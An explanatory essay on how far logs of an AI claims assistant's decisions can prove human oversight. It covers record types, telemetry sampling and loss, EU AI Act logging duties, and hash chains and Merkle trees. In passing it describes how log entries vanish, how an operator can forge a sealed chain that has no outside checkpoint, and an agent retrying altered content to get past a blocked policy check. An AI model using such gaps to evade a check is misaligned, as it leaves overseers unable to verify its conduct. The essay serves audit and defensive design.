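# What logs of an AI system's decisions can and cannot prove about oversight

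## What decision logs are and what they are asked to prove

A decision log is a running record of what someone asked an AI system, what the model answered, which rules a program applied to the answer and who, if anyone, approved the result. Engineers use these logs to trace faults, and complaints departments use them to reconstruct disputes months later. Increasingly, organisations also give them to customers, auditors and regulators as proof that somebody was overseeing the system. It is not clear that a log can prove this, since the organisation under examination usually wrote it.

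A governed AI system is a deployed AI model together with the rules, filters, approval steps and people meant to control what it does. When its conduct is disputed, the audited party is the operator and the software the operator controls. The auditor is whoever has to judge that conduct afterwards from the records, whether an internal reviewer, an outside firm or a regulator. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people use loosely. Accountability is the goal of being able to establish whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. A system has auditability if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to establish this. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence.

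### One query through a claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer's AI claims assistant handles 10,000 queries in a month. It sends 400 of them to a human reviewer, who approves 392 unchanged and overrides 8, meaning the reviewer rejects or changes the assistant's proposal. The remaining 9,600 go through without human review.

One of the 400, q-7316, begins when a policyholder writes that a water heater has burst and ruined a floor, and asks whether the policy covers it. The harness, which is the software that runs the model, calls its tools and usually writes its log, looks up the policy wording and passes it to the model with the question and the insurer's standing instructions. The model drafts an answer that the policy covers the damage and the insurer should pay €3,800. The harness logs all of this. A separate program, the policy check, then compares the draft with the insurer's rules,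 one of which holds every payment above €2,500 for review, and records the result. The draft goes into the queue of a reviewer, who opens it and presses "approve". The review screen's software writes an entry with the reviewer's account name and the time. The payment system then sends the money and writes its own entry. A shared identifier lets the insurer combine these entries into one record.

| Field | Entry | Component that writes it |
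|---|---|---|
| Identifier | q-7316 | Harness |
| Question | Received 10:02:11; text stored separately | Harness |
| Documents retrieved | Policy wording v12, clauses 4.1 (water damage) and 4.3 (exclusions) | Harness |
| Versions in force | Model 3.2, standing instructions v41 | Harness |
| Draft answer | Covered; pay €3,800 | Harness |
| Check and result | Payment-limit rule v7: "review" | Policy check |
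| Reviewer's action | Account R-06; opened 10:09:31, approved unchanged 10:09:40 | Review screen |
| Reviewer's reason | (blank) | Review screen |
| Final action | €3,800 sent 10:09:44 | Payment system |

Software that the insurer runs wrote every line of the log. Even the draft answer is there only because the harness recorded it as the model's output. The policyholder's bank holds a separate record of a €3,800 transfer, but that record contains nothing about a rule, a queue or a reviewer.

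Writers disagree about who the audited party includes. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, define it as the agent and the team that runs it, so a payment system under another department could count as independent. A policyholder in a dispute with the whole company would have reason to doubt that the payment system is independent.

### Three kinds of record

The table is a decision record, the entry for one query or action. It lists the input, the output, the versions in force, the checks run and their results. Much of what companies call an audit trail contains less. ISACA, the professional association for information-systems auditors, gives the example of an internal assistant that answers a question about executive pay, perhaps accurately, for an employee with no right to see the figures. The saved prompt and answer would look fine. They are what ISACA calls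 a transcript, because they leave out what the system retrieved, whether the requester had a right to it, and whether a check ran or was bypassed.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry holds, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied, however many events the log contains. If every entry for q-7316 lacked the amount, for example, nobody could tell whether the €2,500 rule applied to it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets a higher standard for records of contested decisions. From the record and the items it cites, a reader should be able to explain the outcome, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. The blank reason field would count against the insurer under that standard.

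An intervention log records each time a control or a person blocked, changed, approved or escalated something. The insurer's log holds the 400 human reviews and an entry for every draft that a filter stopped or changed by itself. These entries are valuable because they preserve the sequence of events. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a log shows an agent reading customer records and then sending an email. It does not show that a policy check blocked an earlier email, that the agent retried with altered content, or that a person approved the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor cannot distinguish a run that was never blocked from a retry that got around the policy. Even in an intervention log, the lack of an entry for a query may mean that nothing intervened or that the intervention was not recorded.

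Exported telemetry consists of the metrics, events and traces that a system sends to an external monitoring store. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes all three. Metrics are running counts, such as tokens used. Events record single occurrences, such as a decision on whether a tool may run. Traces link the timed steps of one request, including any wait for permission to run a tool.

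Engineers designed this data for running a service, and it has gaps that are normal in a dashboard but would be alarming in an audit file. Claude Code redacts the text of prompts by default, and if the script that supplies its login credentials for the store fails, the store receives nothing until the script works again. Cowork, another Anthropic product, exports events only after an administrator sets a destination. Anthropic warns that if the organisation restricts network traffic and has not allowed that destination, the system silently drops the data. OpenTelemetry is the open standard behind these exports, and its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the event that holds a model call's input and output opt-in. OpenTelemetry also lets an operator keep only a set share of traces, such as 5%. At that rate, about 500 of the insurer's 10,000 queries would leave a trace, and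 there is roughly a two in three chance that none of the 8 overrides would be among them.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, show the difference with an insurer much like this one, whose assistant wrongly tells a claims officer that the policy covers burst-heater damage. Operational telemetry shows that the request took 1.8 seconds and used 3,100 tokens, but not whether the model was given the exclusion clause or whether a human reviewed the answer. They therefore ask for a full trace of every request whose output could become a record, and accept sampling only for the telemetry.

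The insurer's software generates the telemetry entries it exports, and the monitoring company stores them. Because the entries sit on another company's server, they are easy to mistake for outside evidence.

### Five claims that one sentence can hide

Suppose the insurer's annual report states that "a person reviews every large payment". Nobody can check this claim as written. Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems does not supply these details for any particular claim. A checkable version might be "every payment above €2,500 that the assistant proposed in September had, under version 7 of the rule, an approval in the review log before the money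 left".

Even then, people take the sentence to mean at least five different things about a query like q-7316:

1. The insurer had configured a control.
2. The control ran on this query.
3. The control's verdict took effect.
4. A person looked.
5. That person's judgement could have changed the outcome.

A settings file is good evidence that the insurer had configured the payment rule, but not of anything further down the list. Zhao and colleagues say that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. If the policy check was down for an hour and the harness let drafts through, the settings file would look the same. The auditor needs an entry from the check itself for this query, with the rule's version and a result.

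A logged check result does not prove that the check could stop anything, because operators can run a check in a trial mode that records verdicts without blocking actions. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) concede in *Traccia*, a description of a monitoring product written largely by its vendor, that logging what a system does neither enforces a policy nor stops unwanted behaviour. For q-7316, the money left four seconds after the approval, which fits a payment that waited for the reviewer but also one that was going out anyway. The 8 overrides are better evidence. If the payment system shows no transfer in the form the assistant had proposed for any of them, then the hold did stop those payments on at least those occasions.

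It is harder to prove that a person looked. The review screen's entry shows only that someone, or something, logged in as R-06 pressed a button nine seconds after opening the item. In a teaching case that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent emails an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no grant for that email. The confirmation shows only that the interface logged an event under a user's account. Some approvals involve no person at the moment of decision. Claude Code's exported events include a source beside each "accept", which distinguishes a user's answer from one given by a configuration setting or an automated hook. In a log without that field, they would all appear simply as approvals.

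When most people talk about oversight, they have in mind the last claim, that the reviewer's judgement could have changed the outcome. This requires that the reviewer had the relevant facts, enough time, the authority to refuse, and a refuse button that worked. The 8 overrides suggest that the button worked and that somebody used it, but they reveal little about the other 392 decisions. A 98% approval rate is equally consistent with nearly every draft being right and with the reviewer having stopped reading after the first morning of the month. Zhao and colleagues make the same reservation, that even the best-documented approval does not show what the approver understood.

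### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log's reliability depends on three properties, each of which can fail while the other two hold. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since they were written. Completeness means that every event of the stated kind has an entry. Truth means that the entries match what happened.

A visitors' book at a reception desk can lose its integrity, completeness or accuracy while keeping the other two. If the receptionist spills coffee on a page and replaces it with an exact copy, the book is still complete and accurate but has lost its integrity, and a later reader cannot tell the honest copy from a forged one. If a visitor comes in through the loading bay, the book is incomplete, even though every entry is accurate and nobody has altered the pages. If a visitor signs in under a false name, the book is inaccurate, even though it has an entry for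 everyone who came in and nobody has altered it.

Software produces the same failures. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) reports one in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three tool calls in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and leaves both the reply and the rejection out of the saved record. The record contains nothing false, but a reader cannot tell from it that anything is missing.

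Dai and colleagues sort the ways a record can go wrong into omissions, rewrites and fabrications. Omissions break completeness, while rewrites and fabrications break truth. If the harness does any of these while writing the log, the log still has integrity, because nobody changes it afterwards. A seal such as a hash chain therefore exposes later changes to the log, but not faults introduced as it was written.

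Truth is the hardest of the three to test from the record alone. Brandes built four mechanical checks for decision records, and a false record passes all of them. People can also falsify records. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who reported a change in their organisation called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, put events into favourable categories, or falsified entries.

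If the insurer's monthly figures come from the log, then 10,000, 400, 392 and 8 are counts of log entries, and a payment made by an unlogged route would not change any of them.

### Four views of what the records prove

One view is that complete records are the basis of accountability. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) want technical events tied to the approvals and waivers behind them, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. The hashed ledger that Naik and colleagues describe rests on the view that cryptography can make the operator's own record trustworthy. Dai and colleagues conclude instead that a record becomes evidence only when a second writer outside the audited party's control has also kept one. Zhao and colleagues' caution about approvals points towards a fourth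 view, that even a well-recorded approval does not in itself amount to oversight.

They differ in who wrote the record and what it could have left out. For q-7316, the insurer's software wrote every line, and it could have left out, for example, a second payment or the fact that the reviewer never read the exclusion clause.

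## The view that complete records make oversight accountable

Suppose q-7316 dates from September, and in December another policyholder complains that the insurer refused her an almost identical claim. The insurer cannot settle the matter by asking the assistant both questions again, because the vendor may have replaced the model, someone may have edited the standing instructions, and a language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. The insurer therefore cannot recover most of what it did not record in September.

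This is the best reason for logging every decision and not only the troublesome ones. Nobody knew in September which decisions people would dispute in December, and q-7316 looked routine at the time. A settings file cannot replace the record of a run.

Nian and colleagues tested how much an investigator can recover without logs. In their method, AI agents embed a faint statistical signal in their choice of words, and an investigator with the right key can later identify which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, correct attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, though rival methods reached about 4% at most. The method cannot show whether the agents complied with a policy, and it works only if someone arranged for the signal beforehand, which is itself a kind of record-keeping.

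Complete records also make comparison possible. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system whose assistant drafts notes of patients' visits. Months after the launch, the safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups to abnormal test results, many of them after visits where the clinician had used the assistant. To judge whether the assistant contributed, the office needs to know how often clinicians accepted its drafts almost unedited, both in the visits that went wrong and in the visits that went well, which a file of complaints would omit.

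In another of their imagined cases, a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The bank has to find out which model version was live, which prompt template it used and who approved the rollout. In many companies, these facts are scattered across deployment logs, configuration files and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues propose a shared ledger in which people enter approvals, waivers of a standard control, and attestations, such as a statement that a licence permits the use of a dataset. Each entry records who made the decision, the reason, the systems it covers and any conditions. For the insurer, such a ledger would add the history behind q-7316, such as who set the payment limit at €2,500 and what reason they gave.

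Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that software teams could adopt an audit trail without much work. They leave to future research how auditors would use the trail and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour. The case for complete records so far rests mostly on what is impossible without them.

### What an auditor has to be able to answer

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and they derive five conditions for auditability from the parts of a finished verdict. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding of "comply" or "violate", r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection on the record. If the evidence for any of these is missing, the verdict is either incomplete or should not be trusted.

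| Condition | Auditor's question | What the record of q-7316 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (s) | What happened? | A payment of €3,800 and the draft behind it |
| Lifecycle coverage (c) | In what context? | A check that sent the draft to review, but no word on any earlier draft |
| Policy checkability (ν) | Did it comply? | Enough to decide on the payment limit: amount, rule version, approval |
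| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who was responsible? | Account R-06, but not the author of instructions v41 |
| Evidence integrity (σ) | Can anyone trust the record? | No visible protection against later edits |

A log can list an action without describing it, so Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability in two ways. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that have an entry. Record fidelity is the share of required fields retained in each entry. A log that records every database call but omits the query and the result has high coverage and low fidelity.

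For lifecycle coverage, Nian and colleagues have no settled way to tell a phase that never happened from one that was not logged. They suggest the software may need to write an explicit marker when each phase begins and another when it ends. The insurer's auditor could then tell a draft that passed a filter from one that never reached it.

The scheme covers only what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which are rules that a program can check from recorded fields, such as "a payment above the limit needs an approval first". It does not cover rules such as "treat claimants fairly". Nian and colleagues also leave each organisation to decide how much coverage is enough, and they have not yet taken a complete audit of a working system through to a verdict. Their five conditions help identify what a log lacks, but nobody has shown that a log that meets them leads to sound verdicts.

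### What the insurer's records would settle

With a full decision record for each of the 10,000 queries, the insurer could run a search to list every query on which the payment check ran, with the rule version and the result. It could count the entries that have no result, where either the check was down or its entry was lost. It could also find any payments above €2,500 among the 9,600 queries that skipped human review.

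Suppose this last search finds twelve payments, all logged under version 6 of the rule, which had a limit of €5,000. In that case, the assistant complied with the rule in force at the time, and the insurer should ask when version 7 was due and who switched it on late. Without the version field, these payments would look like breaches of the present limit.

Such a search works only if the fields exist and the entries join up, and an organisation may discover that they don't in the middle of an inquiry. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026), an essay by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes a rehearsal. A team takes one recent case in which the output of an AI system changed a consequential step, and rebuilds it from records, against the clock, into a short file that an independent reviewer can follow. The file has four parts:

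- the timestamped events, from the input to the final action, with any human edits
- the system in force at the time, including the model version, instructions, settings and the approvals for material changes
- the inputs that shaped the outcome, and where they came from
- the person responsible for review, the checks that took place, monitoring data for the period, and the reasons for any later changes

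Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours for some workflows and adjusting the time to the risk. He treats a failed drill as a sign of a weakness, not proof of wrongdoing, and says a named person should repair it before the team tries again.

In a drill on q-7316, the insurer could quickly produce the events and the policy clauses. It would have more trouble documenting the system in force, because the table lists version 41 of the instructions but not who approved it.

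One drill reveals very little about 10,000 cases. If the insurer cannot rebuild 5% of its cases, a drill on a randomly chosen case has a one in twenty chance of finding one of them. Twenty drills have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one, and it takes 59 drills to raise the chance above 95%. The team would do better to draw cases from complaint letters or bank payments than from the log, because a case that left no log entry would never be selected. Bouzoukas reports no trial of the method, but it takes so little effort that an organisation could simply try it.

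### Decision, control, execution and effect

The last line of the insurer's record, "€3,800 sent", is only the payment system's own report of the transfer. A hurried reader might take it to cover the approval, the instruction to pay and the arrival of the money as well. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) specifies a record format that keeps these events apart by using four types of record, each covering one stage.

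| Record type | What it reports | Example for q-7316 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A ruling on the draft, such as release, block or escalate to a person | Release €3,800 |
| Control | The dispatch or receipt of an instruction, or a failure to deliver it | The harness orders the payment; the payment system acknowledges the order |
| Execution | The executor's account of what it did | The payment system reports the transfer |
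| Effect | The state that somebody observed afterwards | The policyholder's bank account shows the money |

A record that one stage happened is not evidence that the next one did. The harness may have dispatched an order that never arrived, and a payment system that received the order may have failed to carry it out. AIREP also requires each effect record to identify the observer as the executor itself, an independent party or unknown. When a payment system confirms its own transfer, the confirmation is an additional observation but not an independent one.

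The format lets an auditor compare the authorised action with the executed one. Each control record holds a digest of the authorised action, and each execution record holds a digest of the action that the executor reports. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different digest. If R-06 approved €3,800 and the payment system reported sending €8,300, the two digests would differ, showing the auditor that something changed between approval and payment. If the digests match, the two recorded descriptions agree, but the payment system could still have reported a transfer that it never made.

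When one of the two records is absent, the comparison returns "missing" rather than a pass. AIREP has five possible results for each check: satisfied, failure, missing, not evaluated and indeterminate. Reporting missing records separately is a good rule for any audit of logs, since people easily take the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing went wrong.

AIREP also grades how far a reader can rely on a record's origin and preservation. AIREP-Core means that the record has the right structure and its digest matches its contents, but a forger could meet both conditions by inventing the whole record. AIREP-Authenticated adds a signature made with a key that the verifier has already accepted as the producer's. AIREP-Witnessed adds a signed note from an independent party that states the chain's length, its latest entry and the time, so nobody can later cut off entries up to that point without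 detection.

None of the three classes shows whether a record is true. Abak states that a producer with a valid key can sign a false report or omit events from the evidence it supplies. The format also lets a record name a policy without including the policy's exact text at the time, and an auditor may then be unable to reapply the old rule. AIREP is still experimental. Outside developers have built software for it, but they worked on different versions, so nobody has yet shown that independently built tools can exchange its records.

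### Having a log and having an answer

An auditor under time pressure may tick a box for "decision log available" and move on. In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) calls this the container fallacy, which means treating the presence of a trace or ledger as proof that it answers the auditor's question. The paper's motivating example is Antigravity 1.0, a coding tool that reportedly wiped a drive in December 2025. The damage was obvious, but an investigator would still have had to reconstruct the decision that caused it.

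DEMM-Bench has 64 synthetic cases covering eight kinds of evidence. Solozobov degraded the records in eight set ways and used fixed rules to label what each record could still establish. The labels cover eight properties of a decision, including who acted, with what authority, under which policy and on what basis. He then compared how often several scorers claimed more than the evidence supported. A scorer that accepts any case with a trace and one that checks for a schema each overclaimed on 75% of the cases. A scorer that checks for a ledger overclaimed on half.

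The benchmark also includes a scorer, based on Solozobov's own earlier work, that checks each property separately. It never overclaimed, but its average accuracy was only 56.25%, presumably because it often rejected sufficient evidence.

These percentages do not estimate how often real logs fall short, because Solozobov chose the forms of damage and wrote the labelling rules. Milder damage would have produced lower figures. The result still illustrates the mistake. If the insurer's twelve payments had lost their rule version, all of them would still pass a check that a log exists, but nobody could say whether they complied.

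### What EU law requires

The logging duties in the EU AI Act are much looser than any of these schemes. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The provider is broadly the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Article 12 does not prescribe a list of fields for most systems, and it does not require hash chains or signatures.

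The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by their face. For these systems, Article 12(3) requires the log to hold at least the following:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result, a step that Article 14 on human oversight requires

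Even this list requires the log to record only who verified the match, not what they looked at, how long they took or why they agreed.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

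None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. Many web pages still give the original date for the Annex III uses, August 2026.

In insurance, Annex III of the AI Act covers only systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that handles household claims probably falls outside it, so our insurer's log would be voluntary under the Act. A customer who reads "we keep full AI Act logs" in the insurer's brochure should not assume that any authority checks them.

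Engineers who want more detail than Article 12 gives can look to two standards projects, ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging and prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. A company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but only after the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Neither a draft nor an international standard on its own creates this presumption.

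### How entries disappear without bad faith

Suppose the insurer builds its log on OpenTelemetry, as many engineering teams would. Naik and colleagues describe how such a system models a run as a set of spans, each representing one unit of work. The run for q-7316 might have separate spans for the document search, the model's draft, the policy check, the review and the payment. Together, these spans form a trace. A span can be lost at several points between the harness and the monitoring store.

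A sampler may discard it first. Keeping 5% of traces would probably lose all 8 overrides. Many samplers select traces as they begin, before anyone can know whether a query will end in an override. Tail sampling waits for the rest of the trace and can keep every trace that contains an override, but it has to hold the spans in memory, so it waits only for a limited time. In q-7316, seven and a half minutes passed between the question and the approval. A sampler that waits 30 seconds would have kept or discarded the trace before the reviewer opened the item.

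A span that survives sampling goes into a fixed-size queue in the program's memory, and an exporter sends batches from it over the network. On the morning after a hard frost, when hundreds of pipes have burst, spans may arrive faster than the exporter can send them. Once the queue is full, the software usually discards the surplus, because its designers did not want monitoring to slow down the service. The losses therefore cluster in the busiest hours, when the reviewers are probably most rushed too. If the program crashes, everything still in the queue is also lost.

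The export itself can fail, for example because of a network fault or an expired password. The exporter retries for a set time, then drops the batch. Large installations usually put a collector, a separate program that receives, filters and forwards spans, between the harness and the store. The collector has its own queue and time limit, so it can lose spans in the same ways.

Finally, the store deletes old data. Thirty days of traces may be enough for engineers looking for a slow database, but a policyholder who complains in December about a decision from September would find that its trace had been deleted. All of these settings are reasonable for running a service, but an operator could also use them to hide something, and the resulting gap in the records would look the same.

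Ledgers built for audit can also lose records. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that appends every ruling, action and receipt to a shared file. When the system handled cases one after another, the file held every expected entry. When two programs wrote at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared. The loss rose to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight, and the test with eight also produced 12 torn lines. The software that read the file skipped damaged lines without warning, so only a separate check would have revealed them.

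Jing repaired this by making the writers take turns and forcing each entry onto the disk before the next. The loss then fell to zero with up to eight writers, in five repetitions of each test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing tested only one ledger on one computer. With 10,000 queries a month, the insurer would rarely have several programs writing at once, so it would probably lose far less. An auditor should still worry that the ledger looked perfect in the simplest test, with one writer at a time, because that may be the only test a developer runs.

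The insurer can address accidental loss by numbering every query consecutively on arrival, so that a jump from 7,315 to 7,317 shows up in the log. It can also take the decision record out of the telemetry pipeline and make the payment system wait until the ledger confirms that it has stored the entry. A payment then cannot go through this route without a record, but if the ledger breaks down, nobody gets paid until someone repairs it. That risk is probably acceptable for large payments, but it isn't for a question about office hours.

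### Cost, privacy and the people in the log

Writing the records adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report on a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to answer. The researchers were measuring their own tool, but a claimant would not notice the delay even if it were many times longer. The records also need little storage at this scale. If each record takes up 50 kilobytes, the insurer's 10,000 queries a month produce 500 megabytes.

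Ojewale and colleagues point out that a busy system can produce millions of records, too many for anyone to review by hand. They want software that summarises the records and flags anomalies and policy breaches. The organisation must then also be able to show what that software looked for.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete record of insurance claims holds addresses, bank details and sometimes illnesses, and anyone who breaks into the log gets all of them. Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, which is hard to reconcile with logging everything. Ojewale and colleagues reply that it is better to log metadata than raw text. The log can hold digests and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records kept under stricter access rules.

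A digest lets the insurer prove later that a text is the one it processed, without storing the text in the log. But hashing hides short or predictable data poorly, because a computer can calculate the digests of all ten million amounts between one cent and €100,000 in seconds and see which one matches. To prevent this, the insurer would have to mix a secret random value into each amount before computing the digest, and then give that value to the auditor.

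Redaction can also destroy evidence, since an auditor can't check a блacked-out amount against the payment limit any more than a missing one. Nian and colleagues admit that they have not established which privacy techniques leave enough detail for an audit. A sensible way to begin is to list the rules that auditors must use the log to check, keep the fields needed for those checks, and consider deleting the rest.

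The insurer can then keep different parts of the record for different periods. It might keep the identifier, amount, versions, check results and approval for several years, since they take little space and reveal relatively little. It might keep the policyholder's message and the retrieved documents until the complaints period ends, and let only complaints staff open them. It could delete performance data after a month. Once the message is deleted, its digest can only confirm a copy that someone else has kept, such as the one in the policyholder's mailbox.

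The log also records what employees do. The entry for q-7316 shows that R-06 took nine seconds, and a manager could easily use a month of such entries to rank staff by speed. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the existence of logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers or users, and they want the log to record every access to it. The insurer could also store the list that links R-06 to a name separately, and open it only when a particular case requires it.

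These measures limit who can see the timings but do not remove the conflict. An auditor who wants to know whether R-06 reads the drafts needs much the same data that R-06 might not want a manager to have. If an insurer deletes the timings to protect its staff, it loses one of the few traces of the review.

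## The view that cryptography can make the operator's own record trustworthy

An insurer that keeps its reviewers' timings can also change them. Suppose a complaint about q-7316 arrives in December, and an employee edits the log to show that R-06 opened the item at 10:04:31 instead of 10:09:31. The nine-second review would then appear to have taken more than five minutes, and an ordinary log file would show no trace of the edit. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most AI agents keep their logs in a simple file of this kind, which a malicious tool or add-on can also overwrite.

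Cryptographers can seal log entries so that later changes show, and they can verify the program that writes the entries so that outsiders have less reason to doubt it. People who favour these methods accept that an operator may want to cheat, but they think mathematics and hardware can leave the operator very little room to do so.

### Three entries and a forgery

The simplest seal is a hash chain. Each entry contains the digest of the previous entry, and the program computes a new digest over that whole entry. The digests below are made up and only four characters long, whereas SHA-256, the usual function, produces 64.

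| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q-7316: draft answer, pay €3,800 | 0000 | 8c1f |
| 2 | q-7316: R-06 opened the item at 10:09:31 | 8c1f | 27ab |
| 3 | q-7316: R-06 approved it at 10:09:40 | 27ab | e590 |

The program computes the first digest, 8c1f, from a fixed starting value, 0000, and the content of entry 1. It copies 8c1f into entry 2 before computing that entry's digest, 27ab, and copies 27ab into entry 3 before computing e590. The last digest therefore depends on every character of all three entries.

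When the employee changes 10:09:31 to 10:04:31, the digest of entry 2 changes, say to 61d4. Entry 3 still contains 27ab, so anyone who recomputes the chain will see the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also cause a mismatch.

A more careful forger would also write 61d4 into entry 3 and recompute its digest, which becomes b73e. The whole chain is now consistent, and a laptop could repair 10,000 entries this way in about a second. The only remaining evidence is that the log used to end in e590 and now ends in b73e, and that helps only if somebody outside the insurer kept a copy of e590, known as a checkpoint.

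Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured how much a checkpoint helps to detect tampering. They built a sealed log for AI agents and tampered with it at ten positions in a run of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the final event because no later entry held that event's digest. An edit to any of the other 9,999 events would also have broken the chain, so the 90% detection rate reflects the choice of positions. They then forged ten complete alternative branches of the log. The chain alone exposed none of these, while comparison with an outside checkpoint exposed all ten.

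### Erasing the key after each entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with a related threat, an intruder who takes over the logging computer partway through the month. One could protect each entry with a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute, but the intruder would find the key on the computer and could then forge the old entries as well. Schneier and Kelsey's solution is to keep changing the key. An earlier version of their paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps, which in outline are these:

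1. Before the first entry, the logging computer shares a secret key, A₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere.
2. For each entry j, the logging computer extends the hash chain and uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute a tag over the new digest.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

An intruder who arrives after entry 5,000 finds only the key for entry 5,001. The intruder can hash that key to compute every later one, but can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys. They can therefore delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted computer can recompute every key from A₀, so it will discover the gap when it next receives the log.

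The scheme also encrypts each entry under its own key. The trusted computer can give a complaints officer the keys to a few entries. The officer can then read those entries but cannot alter them or open the rest. This would help with the privacy problem of a complete claims log.

The scheme does not protect entries written after the intruder takes over the computer, because the intruder then controls what it writes. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces Kelsey's own warning that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

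This is a problem when the suspect is the operator. Unlike an intruder who breaks in after entry 5,000, the insurer has run the computer from the start and could have kept a copy of A₀. Anyone who holds A₀ can forge any entry, because the same key makes and checks the tags. The trusted computer would therefore have to belong to someone else, who would have to be sure that the insurer's software erases its keys. Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures, where the key that checks an entry cannot produce one.

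Schneier and Kelsey designed their method for devices that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They say if a reliable connection is always available, the logging computer should simply send each entry to the trusted computer as it is written. The insurer's servers are online all day, so erasing keys would mainly protect entries not yet sent.

### Proving that one entry is among 10,000

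A hash chain is a clumsy way to prove to a single policyholder that q-7316 is in the September log, because the insurer would have to hand over the part of the chain from that entry to the checkpoint, which could be thousands of entries long.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a Merkle tree instead. For a log of four entries, a, b, c and d, the program computes a digest of each entry. It then hashes the digests of a and b together, does the same for c and d, and hashes the two results into a single digest called the root. To prove that c is in the log, the insurer supplies c, the digest of d, and the combined digest of a and b. The policyholder hashes c, hashes the result with the digest of d, hashes the combined digest of a and b with that result, and checks that the final digest matches the root.

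A log of four entries needs two supporting digests, and each doubling of the log adds one more. The insurer's monthly log of 10,000 entries needs at most 14, because 10,000 lies between 2¹³ (8,192) and 2¹⁴ (16,384). At 32 bytes each, 14 digests take up 448 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach compare a 3-kilobyte proof from their tree with an 800-megabyte proof from a hash chain.

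Their scheme also suits the insurer's case better because it treats the logger as untrusted from the first entry. The logger must produce two kinds of proof on request. A membership proof shows that a particular event is in the log. An incremental proof shows that today's log still contains everything in last week's, unchanged and in the same order. With these proofs, an auditor who kept last Friday's root can check a week of additions without rereading the whole month's entries.

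Crosby and Wallach point out, however, that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. In their design, the people who submit events immediately pass the roots they receive to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. A policyholder could do this if the insurer's app returned a signed root whenever she sent a question. She could then demand a membership proof for her question, and the insurer could not later drop it from the log without being caught. She couldn't check the entry for R-06's review this way, because she never saw the review.

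### Timestamps and witnesses

All these seals depend on a copy of the latest digest or root that the insurer cannot change. One way to get such a copy is to send the digest to a timestamping authority, a company that adds the time and signs the pair without ever seeing the log. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for AI agents, combines such a timestamp with a signature over the complete record of a run and a Merkle log for each customer.

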